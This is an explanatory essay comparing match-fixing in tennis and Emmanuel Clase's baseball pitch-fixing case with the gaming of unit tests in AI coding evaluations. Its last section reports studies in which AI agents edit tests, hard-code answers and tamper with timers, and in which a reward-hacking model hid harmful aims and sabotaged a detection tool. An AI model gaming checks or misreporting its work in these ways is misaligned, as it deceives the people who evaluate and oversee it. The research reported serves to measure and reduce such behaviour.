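Two of the failed charges had striking odds behind them. In November 2016 one bettor had placed ten bets that particular games in Affi's matches would last exactly six points, and all ten won. The bookmaker put the odds against this at 81,962 to one. That works out at about one chance in three for each bet, which is reasonable. If the server wins each point with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of a six-point game is

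$$10p^2(1-p)^2\left[p^2+(1-p)^2\right]$$

or about 30% when $p$ is 0.6. Mulcahy nevertheless found the charges unproven. As with the 1.5 million to one at Lord's, the odds suggest that the bettor knew something, but they don't identify the source.

Comparing the two records also misses some corrupt agreements, because an umpire has to lie only when the play goes against the bettors. If the players are evenly matched, a bet on one of them to win the second point of a game will succeed about half the time anyway. The ITIA's decision on the Lithuanian umpire Edvinas Grigaitis describes one suspicious bet that won because the point went the right way on court, and another that needed a false entry. The agency argued that Affi had agreed to manipulate a match in which the required scores then occurred naturally. Mulcahy rejected the charge, holding that an intention to falsify a score was not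 enough.

Some umpires entered scores late instead of falsifying them. While the bookmaker's odds still reflect the old score, an accomplice who has seen the point can bet on something that has already happened. Khalifa (2023), the hearing officer in the case of the Bulgarian umpire Stefan Milanov, recorded that a company working with the agency had reported delayed entries in 2021 matches. Milanov never contested the charges, which counted as an admission under the rules.

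Late score entries are harder to distinguish from honest mistakes. The Italian umpire Francesco Totaro blamed his on a faulty device and said his scoring errors were unintentional, according to ITIA (2025), but he received a lifetime ban. Lorenzo Chiurazzi, also Italian, admitted charges that included late and false entries at a tournament in Perugia in 2021. Yardbarker reports that he was banned for seven and a half years and fined $50,000.

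Percy Flores, a Bolivian umpire, committed 31 breaches in less than a year, including routinely entering false scores. He was banned for 12 years and fined $15,000, according to ITIA's *Bolivian tennis official suspended for 12 years for breaching anti-corruption rules*. Umpires at this level, like the players, earn little. Pavel Atanasov, a Bulgarian umpire, said he earned less than $100 a day at low-level events, according to AP's *Tennis umpire banned for life for manipulating scores and gambling*.

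False entries do not disadvantage the players on court, and an umpire can make them without any player's help, so they should tempt a fixer even more than a thrown game. However, the true score remains in the audio and in the players' memories. An inspector who has the recording can recognise a false entry almost mechanically, whereas a recording of a deliberately lost game may show only a player having a bad few minutes.

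### Alerts and sanctions in 2025

A match alert is a report, usually from a bookmaker, of suspicious betting on a match. ITIA's *Annual Review 2025* records 68 alerts in 2025, down from 95 the year before. Lower-tier men's events accounted for 56 of the 68, with 28 each from the ITF's tournaments and the Challenger circuit one level up. Lewis and colleagues counted 291 betting alerts in 2016. If the two counts use the same definition, the number has fallen by about three-quarters.

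The agency warns that an alert "on its own is not evidence of match-fixing". A bookmaker may have set the odds badly, or bettors may know that a player is tired or injured. The lower tiers also have far more matches, so a high number of alerts there doesn't by itself mean a high rate of corruption.

Alerts can also undercount fixing. In 2025, ITIA proved more cases from behaviour that had triggered no alert than from behaviour that had. The fall in alerts could mean that there is less fixing or that fixers have become better at hiding their bets, as Sargsyan's network did by placing many small stakes.

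Sanctions are no better as a measure of how much fixing there is. The agency lists 47 people sanctioned under the anti-corruption rules in 2025, with penalties ranging from six weeks to life. Some of the offences were years old, and the rules cover betting and failures to report as well as fixing. A new procedure also let the agency decide cases itself when the accused did not respond, which makes cases easier to close. The 2025 total therefore depends on how many cases the agency could finish as well as on how much corruption there was.

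## Baseball: the pitches of Emmanuel Clase, 2023 to 2025

A tennis player who sells a game has to lose at least four points, but a pitcher can sell a single pitch, and a baseball game usually has well over 200. Prosecutors accused Emmanuel Clase, a star relief pitcher for the Cleveland Guardians, of selling pitches from 2023 to 2025. On December 7, 2026, a federal jury in Brooklyn convicted him of conspiring with the gamblers who profited.

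Licensed bookmakers took the bets in the Clase case and paid out on them, so it gives a much better idea of what a fixed sub-outcome is worth than the Lord's case, which involved no known winning bet.

### Balls, strikes and sliders

The strike zone is the space above home plate, roughly between the batter's knees and the middle of the chest. The umpire calls a ball if a pitch misses the zone and the batter doesn't swing. A pitch through the zone is a strike, and so is any pitch the batter swings at and misses. Four balls give the batter a free walk to first base and three strikes put the batter out, so one extra ball helps the batter slightly.

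Bookmakers let customers bet that one of Clase's pitches would be a ball or hit the batter. Customers could also bet on whether its speed would be above or below a line such as 94.95 miles per hour. Clase mostly threw either a fast pitch called a cutter or a slower one called a slider, so anyone who knew which was coming had a large advantage in betting on speed.

A pitcher can fix a bet on speed without throwing a bad pitch. According to the indictment, gamblers with advance information won about $27,000 on May 19, 2023, by betting that a pitch by Clase to the New York Mets would be faster than 94.95 mph. If Clase threw an ordinary cutter, the Guardians lost nothing on the field. Deliberately throwing a ball hurts the team a little more, and a bet on a ball can fail if the batter swings.

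Gamblers could also combine several bets, or legs, into a *parlay*, which pays only if every leg wins. Suppose bets on a ball and on a slow pitch each pay even money, so a $100 bet on either returns $200, including the stake. A $100 parlay on both returns $400 if the sportsbook treats the two as unrelated, but it might pay less because slow pitches such as sliders often miss the zone. Someone who knows that Clase will bounce a slider in the dirt can win both legs with that one tip.

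The gamblers also combined bets on Clase's pitches with other bets whose results they did not know in advance. At fair odds, this doesn't raise the average return on each dollar, since the other bets often lose, but it makes a much larger payout possible from the same stake.

### The scheme as prosecutors described it

In the indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that Clase usually agreed to throw a ball or a slider, often as his first pitch after coming into the game. The gamblers allegedly placed more than a hundred bets on his pitches. Prosecutors gave nine dated examples.

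| Date | What the gamblers bet on | Approximate result |
|---|---|---|
| May 19, 2023 | Faster than 94.95 mph | Won $27,000 |
| June 3, 2023 | Ball, slower than 94.95 mph | Won $38,000 |
| June 7, 2023 | Ball, slower than 94.95 mph | Won $58,000 |
| April 12, 2025 | Ball, slower than 98.45 mph | Won $15,000 |
| April 26, 2025 | Slower than 97.95 mph | Won $11,000 |
| May 11, 2025 | Ball | Won $11,000 |
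| May 13, 2025 | Ball, slower than 99.45 mph | Won $3,500 |
| May 17, 2025 | Ball, slower than 97.95 mph | Won $10,000 |
| May 28, 2025 | Ball | Lost $4,000 |

(A bet on a ball also won if the pitch hit the batter.)

The eight winning examples add up to about $173,500. Prosecutors put the total won on Clase's pitches at $400,000 or more.

None of the indictment's examples comes from 2024. Purdum (2026) reported in *Witness* that one gambler testified the tips dried up because of the scrutiny that followed the betting scandal around the baseball star Shohei Ohtani's interpreter. The scandal broke in March 2024, which is consistent with that testimony, but the indictment lists only some of the alleged fixes.

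A relief pitcher usually can't know before a game whether he will pitch, so Clase and the gamblers had to stay in touch during games, when baseball's rules largely ban players from using phones. According to the indictment, Clase spoke by phone with a gambler for about two minutes during a game on April 26, 2025, and the gamblers won their bets four minutes later. On May 17, he texted the same gambler nearly two hours into the game to ask if he was "ready", and the gamblers won about ten minutes later. The call and the text connect Clase to the bets far more directly than any recording of the pitches could.

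The indictment describes no bribes before April 2025. On April 13, the day after a winning bet, Clase allegedly asked the gambler to send some of the money to the Dominican Republic, and said it was for repairs at "the country house". A month later he allegedly provided $2,500 of his own money to bet on one of his pitches.

These sums are small compared with Clase's five-year, $20 million contract, but prosecutors argued that he was short of cash. They told the jury that his bank balance had fallen below $3,500, that he owed American Express $62,000, and that he wanted to be "a hero to his friends" without spending his own money. These details come from *Brooklyn jury finds Guardians' Emmanuel Clase guilty on all 4 conspiracy counts* (2026), a summary of other outlets' reports that Inquisitr produced with AI tools.

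Prosecutors alleged that Clase brought in his teammate Luis Ortiz in June 2025. Ortiz was a starting pitcher, so he could promise hours before a game that the first pitch of an early inning would be a ball. The first alleged fix was the June 15 pitch against Seattle. For the second, on June 27 against the St. Louis Cardinals, Ortiz and Clase were each to receive about $7,000. The gamblers bet about $18,000, including up to $15,000 in cash that Clase had allegedly supplied, that the first pitch of the third inning would be a ball. Ortiz threw it into the ground, and the bets paid about $37,000.

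Inquisitr reports that at the trial, the government put the gamblers' profit (payout minus stakes) on the June 27 pitch at about $19,000. Bribes of $14,000 would have equaled almost three-quarters of that.

Prosecutors first put the gamblers' total winnings at $450,000 or more, and later at $460,000 or more, which is the sum of their minimums for the two pitchers. Returned stakes may also inflate these totals. The indictment put the winnings on Ortiz's pitches at $60,000 or more. His two pitches paid out about $63,000, of which only about $32,000 was profit, so the $60,000 probably includes stakes. If prosecutors counted the winnings on Clase's pitches the same way, the gamblers' overall profit was well below either total.

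### The verdict

The jury convicted Clase on all four counts:

- wire fraud conspiracy, for a scheme to defraud the sportsbooks
- honest services wire fraud conspiracy, for a scheme to deprive the Guardians and Major League Baseball (MLB) of his honest services
- conspiracy to influence sporting contests by bribery
- money laundering conspiracy

The first count covers May 2023 to June 2025. The other three cover only April to June 2025, when the alleged bribes were paid.

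The jury convicted Ortiz of money laundering conspiracy and acquitted him of the other three charges, according to the Associated Press's *MLB scandal* (2026). The jury also convicted a third defendant, Robinson Vasquez, a gambler and associate of Clase, of wire fraud conspiracy.

Because of Ortiz's acquittals, the claim that he threw two balls for money remains an allegation. The split verdict isn't necessarily inconsistent. To convict Ortiz of the laundering conspiracy, jurors had to be sure that he knew the money came from some kind of crime. To show that he knew, prosecutors alleged in the indictment that Clase told him to have an associate describe one transfer as payment for a horse. They also showed the jury texts in which Ortiz's wife told him to delete all evidence and have the deposit sent in someone else's name. The jurors may have been sure that he knew the money was criminal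 but unsure that he threw the pitches as alleged. This is only a guess, because juries don't give reasons for their verdicts.

The trial focused on 20 pitches, 18 by Clase and two by Ortiz. Defector's *Emmanuel Clase And Luis Ortiz's Guilty Verdict Doesn't Solve Anything* (2026) points out that jurors did not have to decide whether each one was legitimate. They convicted Clase of joining the conspiracies, which doesn't require all 18 of his pitches to have been fixed.

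The judge, Kiyo Matsumoto, had not set a sentencing date when the jury returned its verdict. The charges carry a combined maximum of 65 years in prison, but the range under the federal sentencing guidelines is up to nine years. Any appeal would normally come after sentencing. MLB had not yet announced its findings or punishments, though its rules permanently ban any player who bets on a game he takes part in.

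### The defence's explanation

Clase's lawyers argued that he knew nothing about the bets. They said that two of his associates had duped the gamblers, and that the pitches were ordinary choices based on scouting and strategy. They also told jurors that Clase and his friends shared an interest in dominoes and cockfighting, which is legal in the Dominican Republic, rather than in sports betting. Lawyers for both pitchers asked why their clients would risk lucrative careers for a few thousand dollars.

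In opening statements, the defence also argued that the case relied on a cooperating witness who had admitted deceiving other members of the supposed conspiracy and might not testify, according to Law360's *Feds' Prop Bet Case Based On Lies, MLB Pitchers Tell Jury*. Ortiz's lawyer told the jury that none of the trial's 20,000 exhibits showed his client communicating with any of the gamblers. But the prosecution's account does not depend on such contact, because it describes Clase as the go-between.

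A con man could have duped the gamblers. If he knew that Clase liked to open with a slider outside the zone, he could have sold that habit as inside information and been right often enough to keep his customers. The messages in the indictment are much harder to explain this way. Ten minutes before the game on May 28, 2025, a gambler allegedly texted Clase to ask whether he was "all set", and Clase replied that he was. At the trial, several small-time gamblers testified that they had bet on inside information about the pitches, which they said Clase had passed to three members of his inner circle.

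### What the catcher saw

The catcher crouches behind home plate and has perhaps the best view of any pitch. Bo Naylor, then Cleveland's catcher, caught seven of Clase's 18 disputed pitches. He testified for the defence that he had noticed nothing unusual about them. He said most of them matched the scouting report: "Slider low and away."

Naylor explained that catchers and pitchers study each batter's weaknesses before a game, and that the catcher then suggests the type of pitch and the target. This helps the defence, since a pitch that the catcher asked for looks like a team decision. But under cross-examination, Naylor agreed that the pitcher has the final say. ABC News' *Ex-Cleveland Guardians catcher Bo Naylor testifies he didn't know gamblers bet* (2026) reports that he also said even the best pitchers can't be sure of hitting their target, although Clase had "pretty good command".

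Naylor hadn't known that people could bet on individual pitches, so he had no reason to look for a fix. Knowing probably wouldn't have helped much. Inquisitr reports that the prosecutor Eric Silverberg told the jury in closing arguments that he would not have expected team-mates to spot a fix, and that the same pitch could be "both strategically sound and fixed".

Silverberg's point shows how baseball differs from cricket. A no-ball is always a mistake or a fix, because a bowler gains nothing by overstepping so far. Pitchers routinely throw outside the strike zone on purpose, hoping the batter will swing at a pitch that is hard to hit, so an inspector can't treat a deliberate ball as suspicious. The prior agreement is what makes the pitch corrupt, and an inspector can't detect it from the pitch itself.

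The indictment includes images of several pitches that Clase threw into the dirt, one of them well short of the plate. Ortiz's June 27 pitch was so far from the zone that the catcher failed to retrieve it. A wild pitch suits a fixer because the batter is less likely to swing and the umpire is certain to call it a ball. Amir had the same reason to overstep by so much at Lord's. But pitchers also bounce sliders by accident, so a wild pitch by itself is weak evidence of fixing.

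The fixes usually did the team little harm, and the Guardians won the May 28 game in which the fix went wrong. But the harm wasn't always easy to contain. Ortiz's June 27 pitch bounced, and Pedro Pages hit a home run later in the at-bat. Pages might have done so anyway, but a pitcher who gives away the first pitch can't control how the batter uses the advantage.

### Seven pitches out of eight

A single ball doesn't prove a fix, so the statistical evidence has to come from a series of bets. According to the indictment, one gambler placed about 16 parlays between 2023 and 2025, each including a bet that a particular Clase pitch would be a ball. The parlays covered eight pitches in all, and he was right about roughly seven of them.

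Suppose that 36% of pitches are balls and that each pitch is independent of the others. The chance of seven or more balls in eight is

$$8(0.36)^7(0.64) + (0.36)^8 \approx 0.0043$$

or about 0.4%. The figure of 36% is an assumption, not Clase's own record, and the answer changes quickly with the rate.

| Chance that each pitch is a ball | Chance of seven or more balls in eight |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.13%, or 1 in 775 |
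| 36% | 0.43%, or 1 in 233 |
| 50% | 3.5%, or 1 in 28 |
| 60% | 10.6%, or 1 in 9 |

The relevant rate is how often Clase threw a ball in the same situation, such as a first-pitch slider to a batter who tends to chase. That rate could be well above his true average over all his pitches. If it were 60%, a gambler who had only studied Clase's habits would have about one chance in nine of matching the record.

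The bets on Ortiz's two pitches returned about twice the stake, which implies that the sportsbooks put the chance of a ball at no more than about 50%. If they priced Clase's pitches similarly, the odds against seven or more balls were at least 28 to one or so. A run that unlikely is suspicious, but many honest gamblers have had luckier ones.

Clase threw the eighth pitch on May 28, 2025, against the Los Angeles Dodgers. It was outside the strike zone, but the batter swung, which made it a strike and lost the gamblers about $4,000. Twenty minutes later one of them sent Clase an animated image of a man hanging himself with toilet paper. Clase replied with an image of a sad puppy, although his team had just won.

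Clase apparently did what he had promised on this pitch. Counting it as a success for the fixers would make eight out of eight, but the evidence would be about as strong as it was at the 36% rate. The comparison would then be with the share of all pitches that miss the zone, which is larger than the share that end up as balls. If half of all pitches miss, the chance that eight in a row do is 1 in 256, or about 0.4%.

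A bigger problem is that the calculation depends on how the eight pitches were chosen. If they were all the Clase pitches that the gambler put in such parlays, the calculation is fair. If prosecutors picked them from a longer list, it means very little. At a rate of 36%, someone who bets on 50 random pitches will win about 18 times, and prosecutors could then pick seven wins and one loss to show a jury.

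A winning record is also less surprising when there are many gamblers. If 10,000 customers each bet on eight pitches, about 43 of them would get at least seven right by chance. A sportsbook that accused every such customer would mostly accuse innocent people. The same record is much stronger evidence against a gambler whom the pitcher was texting during games.

Starting from the pitches would be even worse. Suppose Clase threw 2,000 pitches over the period and 720 were balls. Even if all 18 disputed pitches were fixed balls, an inspector who reviewed every ball would see 39 genuine ones for each fixed one and could not reliably tell them apart on video.

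### The alert that started the investigation

According to Inquisitr, the sportsbook FanDuel flagged unusual bets on Ortiz's June 27 pitch, and MLB opened an inquiry within days. Defector credits a firm that monitors betting for suspicious patterns with flagging both of Ortiz's pitches. MLB says it reported the matter to federal law enforcement at the outset. The FBI took both pitchers' phones on July 11, and the November indictment alleged conduct going back to May 2023.

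Betting alerts can detect fixed pitches that video misses, because they rely on a much rarer event. Umpires call balls all the time, but it is rare for a handful of people to bet $18,000 that the first pitch of the third inning will be one. The sportsbook could notice those bets without judging whether the pitch looked odd. Investigators could then look for messages and payments around that one pitch instead of thousands.

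Still, the alert came late. The gamblers had allegedly won $38,000 and $58,000 on single pitches within five days in June 2023, two years before the inquiry began. Monitoring led to the case but did not stop most of the scheme. The alert concerned Ortiz, whom the jury acquitted of the fixing charges. The case against Clase emerged only from the investigation that followed.

### A limit, a ban or an open market

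MLB and its sportsbook partners responded in 2025 by capping bets on individual pitches at $200 and excluding them from parlays. The gamblers staked about $18,000 on Ortiz's June 27 pitch. Under the cap, they would need about 90 accounts to bet that much. If each account won about $200 at even money, the profits from 70 of them would go to paying the $14,000 in alleged bribes. Each extra account would also require another person, who might talk, or another false identity, which the sportsbook might catch.

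The parlay rule prevents bettors from combining these bets for a larger payout. If bets on a ball and a slow pitch each paid even money and the sportsbook treated them as unrelated, a $200 parlay on both would make a profit of $600. Covering the bribes would then take 24 accounts instead of 70.

A fix is still possible under a cap, though. Sargsyan's tennis network avoided notice by having recruits place many small bets. The gamblers around Clase were already using several accounts, and one had allegedly asked someone else to open a second account for him. A cap might push the remaining fixers toward the small, scattered bets that are hardest to detect. It also wouldn't deter a pitcher who gives tips to friends as a favour, as prosecutors said Clase did at first, because the winnings wouldn't have to cover a bribe.

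The case for banning bets on single pitches starts with how little anyone would lose. Such a bet adds nothing to the game itself, and one player can almost decide its outcome. Defector goes further and argues that betting, particularly prop betting, has made fans doubt whether what they see is real. On this view, punishing two pitchers leaves the underlying problem in place. If no sportsbook offers the bet, a pitcher has no fixed pitch to sell to bettors, and nobody needs to work out whether he threw a slider in the dirt to help a bettor.

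The main argument for keeping legal markets open is that they produce alerts and records. Without FanDuel's report, MLB might never have looked at Ortiz's pitch. Prosecutors also used details of individual bets to reconstruct years of alleged fixing. An illegal bookmaker has no duty to report anything. A ban also might not stop people from buying fixes. Majeed found a buyer for no-balls that no legal bookmaker took bets on, although the buyer was an undercover reporter.

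The argument for openness would be stronger if the alerts had come sooner. It also depends on how many gamblers would move to illegal bookmakers after a ban and whether those bookmakers would accept large bets on a single pitch, neither of which is obvious. If they accepted only small bets, a ban would give regulators less information but would also take away most of the fixers' income.

A low cap on bets and a ban on parlays seem a sensible compromise, because they remove most of the money while keeping the bets on record. Their effect will be hard to measure, since a fall in alerts would be as ambiguous as it is in tennis.

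## Unit tests in coding evaluations

A simple bet on one of Clase's pitches paid the same amount whatever happened in the rest of the game. A unit test is a similarly small event, but passing one can earn nothing or the whole reward, depending on how the agent does on the other tests.

### How a test suite scores a repair

SWE-bench, the larger benchmark from which the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified were drawn, consists of real repairs to open-source software. Each task pairs a user's complaint with the change a human developer made to resolve it. The benchmark's creators kept only repairs that came with changes to the tests. According to *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), they then ran those tests to confirm that they failed before the repair and passed after it.

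Scoring an agent takes four steps:

1. The agent reads the complaint and the code, and writes a *patch*, a set of changes to the code.
2. The evaluation software applies the patch and adds the human developer's tests, which the agent has not seen.
3. The software runs two groups of tests. One group failed on the old code and should now pass if the bug is gone. The other group passed on the old code and should still pass if the patch has broken nothing.
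4. A program called a parser reads the log of the test run and records which tests passed. The patch succeeds only if every test in both groups did.

In everyday programming, an agent can usually read the tests before it writes the code, and this makes cheating easy. Suppose the task is to write a function that converts Roman numerals to ordinary numbers, and the only test checks that XIV becomes 14. This code passes:

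```python
def roman_to_number(text):
    if text == "XIV":
        return 14
    return 0
```

No Roman numeral stands for 0, so the function is wrong on every other input. Adding more visible tests would not help much, because the agent could write a special case for each one.

A passed test shows only that the code gives the right answer for one input. Developers assume that code that converts the Roman numeral XIV correctly will also convert IX. This is normally reasonable, because the easiest way to get XIV right is to write a working converter. The assumption fails when the code treats the test's input as a special case.

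### What the last failing test is worth

Suppose a suite has 20 tests and a perfect result earns a reward of 1. The aggregation rule decides how much each test contributes.

| Tests passed | Reward if proportional | Reward if all must pass |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1 |

If an agent has passed 19 of 20 tests, the last one is worth a twentieth of the reward under proportional scoring and the whole reward under all-must-pass scoring. All-must-pass scoring works like the parlays on Clase's pitches, in which every leg had to win for the bet to pay out.

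If a task has 20 tests and gives a reward of 1 only when all of them pass, an agent that is failing five tests gains nothing by gaming one of them. The value of gaming a test therefore depends on how likely the agent is to pass the others. If it passes each of the other 19 independently with probability $q$, gaming a test it would otherwise fail raises its expected reward by $q^{19}$. If the reward is instead proportional to the number of tests passed, the gain is always 0.05.

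| Chance of passing each other test | Gain from gaming one test, all must pass | Gain, proportional |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 85% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 95% | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 99% | 0.83 | 0.05 |

All-must-pass scoring gives a strong agent much more reason to game a single test than a weak agent, which has little. Real tests aren't independent, since an agent that has understood a bug tends to pass most of them together. Passing all of the other 19 is therefore more likely than the table suggests, which makes the last test more valuable.

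Under proportional scoring, an agent gets 0.75 for doing nothing if the broken code already passes 15 of the 20 tests. An all-must-pass rule makes more sense for bug repairs, because passing those 15 tests doesn't mean the bug is partly fixed. But under that rule, one small check can decide the full reward.

### Tests that no correct program can pass

Passing an ordinary test doesn't show whether an agent did the work. For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered tests to contradict the written specification. They told the agents that the specification took priority, so any pass was a violation. The cheating rate is the share of these impossible tasks that an agent passes, and it should be zero.

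The benchmark has two variants:

- **One-off.** A single test has the wrong expected answer. In one task, the agent must count the numbers in a range that meet certain conditions. The correct count for one of the test inputs is 2, but the altered test requires 3.
- **Conflicting.** The original test stays, and a copy with a different expected answer joins it. The same input must now produce two different results.

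The one-off variant is the closest thing in AI evaluation to a spot-fix. All but one of its tests are sound, so the agent needs only one false answer to get a perfect score.

Zhong and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to write the alterations. For the SWE-bench tasks, they kept only the altered suites that failed both with the human repair and with no repair, which left 349 tasks in each variant. They also altered 103 puzzles from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, but could not apply this check to them because the puzzles lack standard solutions.

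The agents could read and edit the test files, but they had instructions not to change the tests and to stop and explain if they found a flawed one. Many cheated anyway on the one-off SWE-bench tasks.

| Model | Developer | Cheating rate, one-off SWE-bench tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Anthropic | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 48% |
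| o3 | OpenAI | 39% |

GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the conflicting tasks, Opus 4.1 on 50% and o3 on 49%. Two conflicting tests are harder to satisfy, because a simple special case can't return two answers to the same input. That might explain why GPT-5 cheated less on these tasks, but o3 cheated more, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation.

GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench puzzles when it had no tools and so could not edit the test files. When Zhong and colleagues gave the models tools, most cheated more on the puzzles, even when their honest scores fell.

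The agents cheated in four main ways. Some edited the tests, which resembles Affi's false entries, and some wrote special cases like the one for XIV, which are similar to Amir's no-ball. Others changed the comparison so that any answer would count as correct, or made the code behave differently each time a test called it. On the one-off tasks, OpenAI's models mostly wrote special cases, while the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, mostly edited the tests.

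Agents also cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent may have to understand a complicated codebase even to cheat in it. Another possible reason is the incentive to cheat when only one test still fails, since an agent on an easy task can pass everything except the altered test. But these agents were not earning rewards during the experiment, so that incentive could have affected them only through habits picked up in training.

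The rates are not estimates of how often these models game ordinary tests, because the tasks were impossible to pass legitimately. Most real tasks can be done honestly, and doing so is often easier than gaming the tests.

### What reduces cheating

Hiding the tests cut the cheating rate to almost zero. This is the most direct evidence so far for the fifth property in the hypothesis, that corruption is easier when the parties know exactly which check will count. An agent can't write a special case for an input it has never seen. Most of the few remaining passes came from code that was general enough to handle unexpected tests.

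Hiding the tests also lowered the agents' scores on the original, possible tasks. Tests often contain details that the written request leaves out, so an honest programmer benefits from reading them. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored those scores. This worked well against Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing the tests, but it could not stop agents from writing special cases for the specific test inputs.

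The wording of the instructions strongly affected how often models cheated on the conflicting puzzles. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% with loose instructions to 1% with the strictest ones, which told it to stop if the tests were flawed and not to shape the code around them. With the strictest instructions, o3 still cheated 33% of the time. The wording made no significant difference to the models' scores on the original puzzles. The effect was much smaller on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, where GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 66% to 54% and Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

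Letting the agent stop worked better there. By default, an agent that failed the tests received feedback and had to keep trying. Zhong and colleagues added an option to flag the task for a human and end the run. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting tasks dropped from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%, although Opus 4.1's changed much less. The OpenAI models seem to have cheated partly because they had no acceptable way to give up.

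Allowing repeated submissions with feedback had a modest effect. Averaged over the models, it raised the cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38% and the honest pass rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83%.

Zhong and colleagues also asked language models to read the transcripts of successful attempts and flag cheating. Because every pass on an impossible task is a violation, the share flagged is an unusually clean estimate of how much cheating the models can detect. The models flagged 86–89% of the cheating on the puzzles. On SWE-bench, Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 42–50% and Claude Opus 4 flagged 57–65%.

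One case that Opus 4 missed shows why cheating is harder to detect in the larger tasks. The task was to stop some database software from relying on outdated setting names, but the altered test required an outdated name to take precedence. The agent wrote code that passed the test and justified it as "backward compatibility", a legitimate reason for supporting old names. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the agent had invented an excuse or misunderstood the request, just as it is hard to tell whether a pitcher threw a slider into the dirt on purpose.

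### When gamed tests become training rewards

In an evaluation, a gamed test gives one misleading score. In training, it can also change how the model behaves afterwards.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They trained a model on coding tasks from the company's real training runs, choosing tasks with graders that a model could exploit. Beforehand, they taught the model some ways to do this, through either additional training documents or instructions in the prompt. The hacks made a test run report success whether or not the code worked, which corrupted the whole score at once. The evaluation group METR reported a similar case, in which o3 tampered with the timer used to calculate its score.

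The model learned to game the tests. At about the same point in training, it began to behave badly even where it had no test to pass. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half of its responses included reasoning about how to hide harmful aims behind a friendly answer. It also cooperated with malicious requests. In 12% of attempts at working on the code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage a tool for detecting reward hacking.

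Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chats but left much of the bad behaviour in place when it worked as an agent. Preventing the hacking and using more varied safety training were both more successful.

As a third remedy, MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model during training that gaming the tests was acceptable. The model still gamed them, but most of its wider misbehaviour disappeared. That misbehaviour seems to have come from the model learning to act like a system that breaks rules, which it learned much less when gaming the tests was allowed.

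The study shows that gamed tests can have these effects, but not how often they do in practice, because the researchers deliberately chose vulnerable tasks and taught the model how to exploit them. Still, the tasks came from real training runs, which makes the result more worrying than one from an artificial game.

### Wrong code that passes in good faith

Incorrect code can also pass because the tests are too weak, even if the agent didn't try to game them. On SWE-bench, the agent can't see the tests used to score it, so it can't write special cases for them unless it has seen them before, for example in its training data. Two studies from 2025 still found many incorrect patches that passed.

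In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write additional tests. They ran these on the human repair and the agents' patches, and manually reviewed cases where the results differed. One task involved a function that fits a curve to pairs of *x* and *y* values and had to cope with missing data. An agent from IBM wrote a patch that removed the missing values from each list separately. The patch passed the original test, which had missing values in both *x* and *y*. But when only *x* had a gap, the lists ended up with different lengths and the function stopped with an error.

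The study also found that the parser in SWE-bench's grader misread many test logs, sometimes because a test's entry ran over two lines and the parser recorded a comment as the test's name. These errors affected the official list of tests for 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, though most didn't change a verdict. Yu and colleagues corrected the parser and rescored the agents on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection of tasks.

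| Finding | SWE-bench Lite (300 tasks) | SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with inadequate tests | 23 | 26 |
| Wrong patches exposed by new tests | 170 | 92 |
| Wrong patches exposed by the corrected parser | 64 | 79 |
| Wrong patches in total | 176 | 169 |
| Leaderboard places that changed | 18 of 44 | 11 of 45 |

Some patches failed for both reasons, so the two middle rows add up to more than the totals. Some tasks appear in both benchmarks, and the study found inadequate tests in 36 distinct tasks.

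The corrections to each agent's score were small, but they changed the rankings. On SWE-bench Verified, Amazon's agent had led with 55.0%, followed by an agent called devlo with 54.2%. The corrections removed seven passes from Amazon's agent and three from devlo, which left them tied at 53.6%.

The true number of wrong patches is probably higher, because the method could test only tasks that at least one agent had apparently solved, and a language model won't generate every missing test. Human review doesn't solve the problem either. The 93 professional developers who reviewed tasks for SWE-bench Verified missed the weak tests in 26 of the tasks they approved.

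Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, tried to estimate the overall error rate. They examined all 877 patches that had passed tasks in SWE-bench Verified for three leading agents. The benchmark runs only the test files that the human developer changed for the repair. When the researchers also ran each project's other tests, they found that 68 of the patches (7.8%) had broken something.

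Wang and colleagues then had a language model write tests designed to give different results for an agent's patch and the human one. The results differed for 260 patches, or 29.6%. A patch that differs isn't necessarily wrong, since a bug may have several good fixes. They examined 77 of the 260 by hand and judged 22 to be definitely wrong and 4 definitely right. They could not classify the other 51, usually because the complaint did not specify what the software should do.

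If the same share of all 260 were wrong, about 74 patches would be wrong. Adding the 23 that only the project's own tests had caught brings the total to 97, or about 11% of the 877. On that estimate, the three agents' average success rate of 58.5% was about 6.4 percentage points too high.

The 11% figure counts all the unclear patches as correct. If they were all wrong, the figure would be about 31%. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between, and depends partly on what users would have wanted.

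One of the wrong patches looks a lot like gaming. A geometry program gave a false error about imaginary coordinates when a particular setting was off. The agent made the program skip the check for these coordinates whenever the setting was off, which removed the false error but also let invalid points through. The patch addressed the symptom the user had reported, and the hidden tests covered only that symptom. The agent had not seen the tests, so a poor diagnosis is enough to explain the patch.

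Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating in ImpossibleBench, but it does not fix weak tests. SWE-bench's tests were already hidden and still passed wrong code. The remedy for that is better tests, which Yu and colleagues generated for an average of only $1.60 per task in model fees, though they also needed people to review the results.

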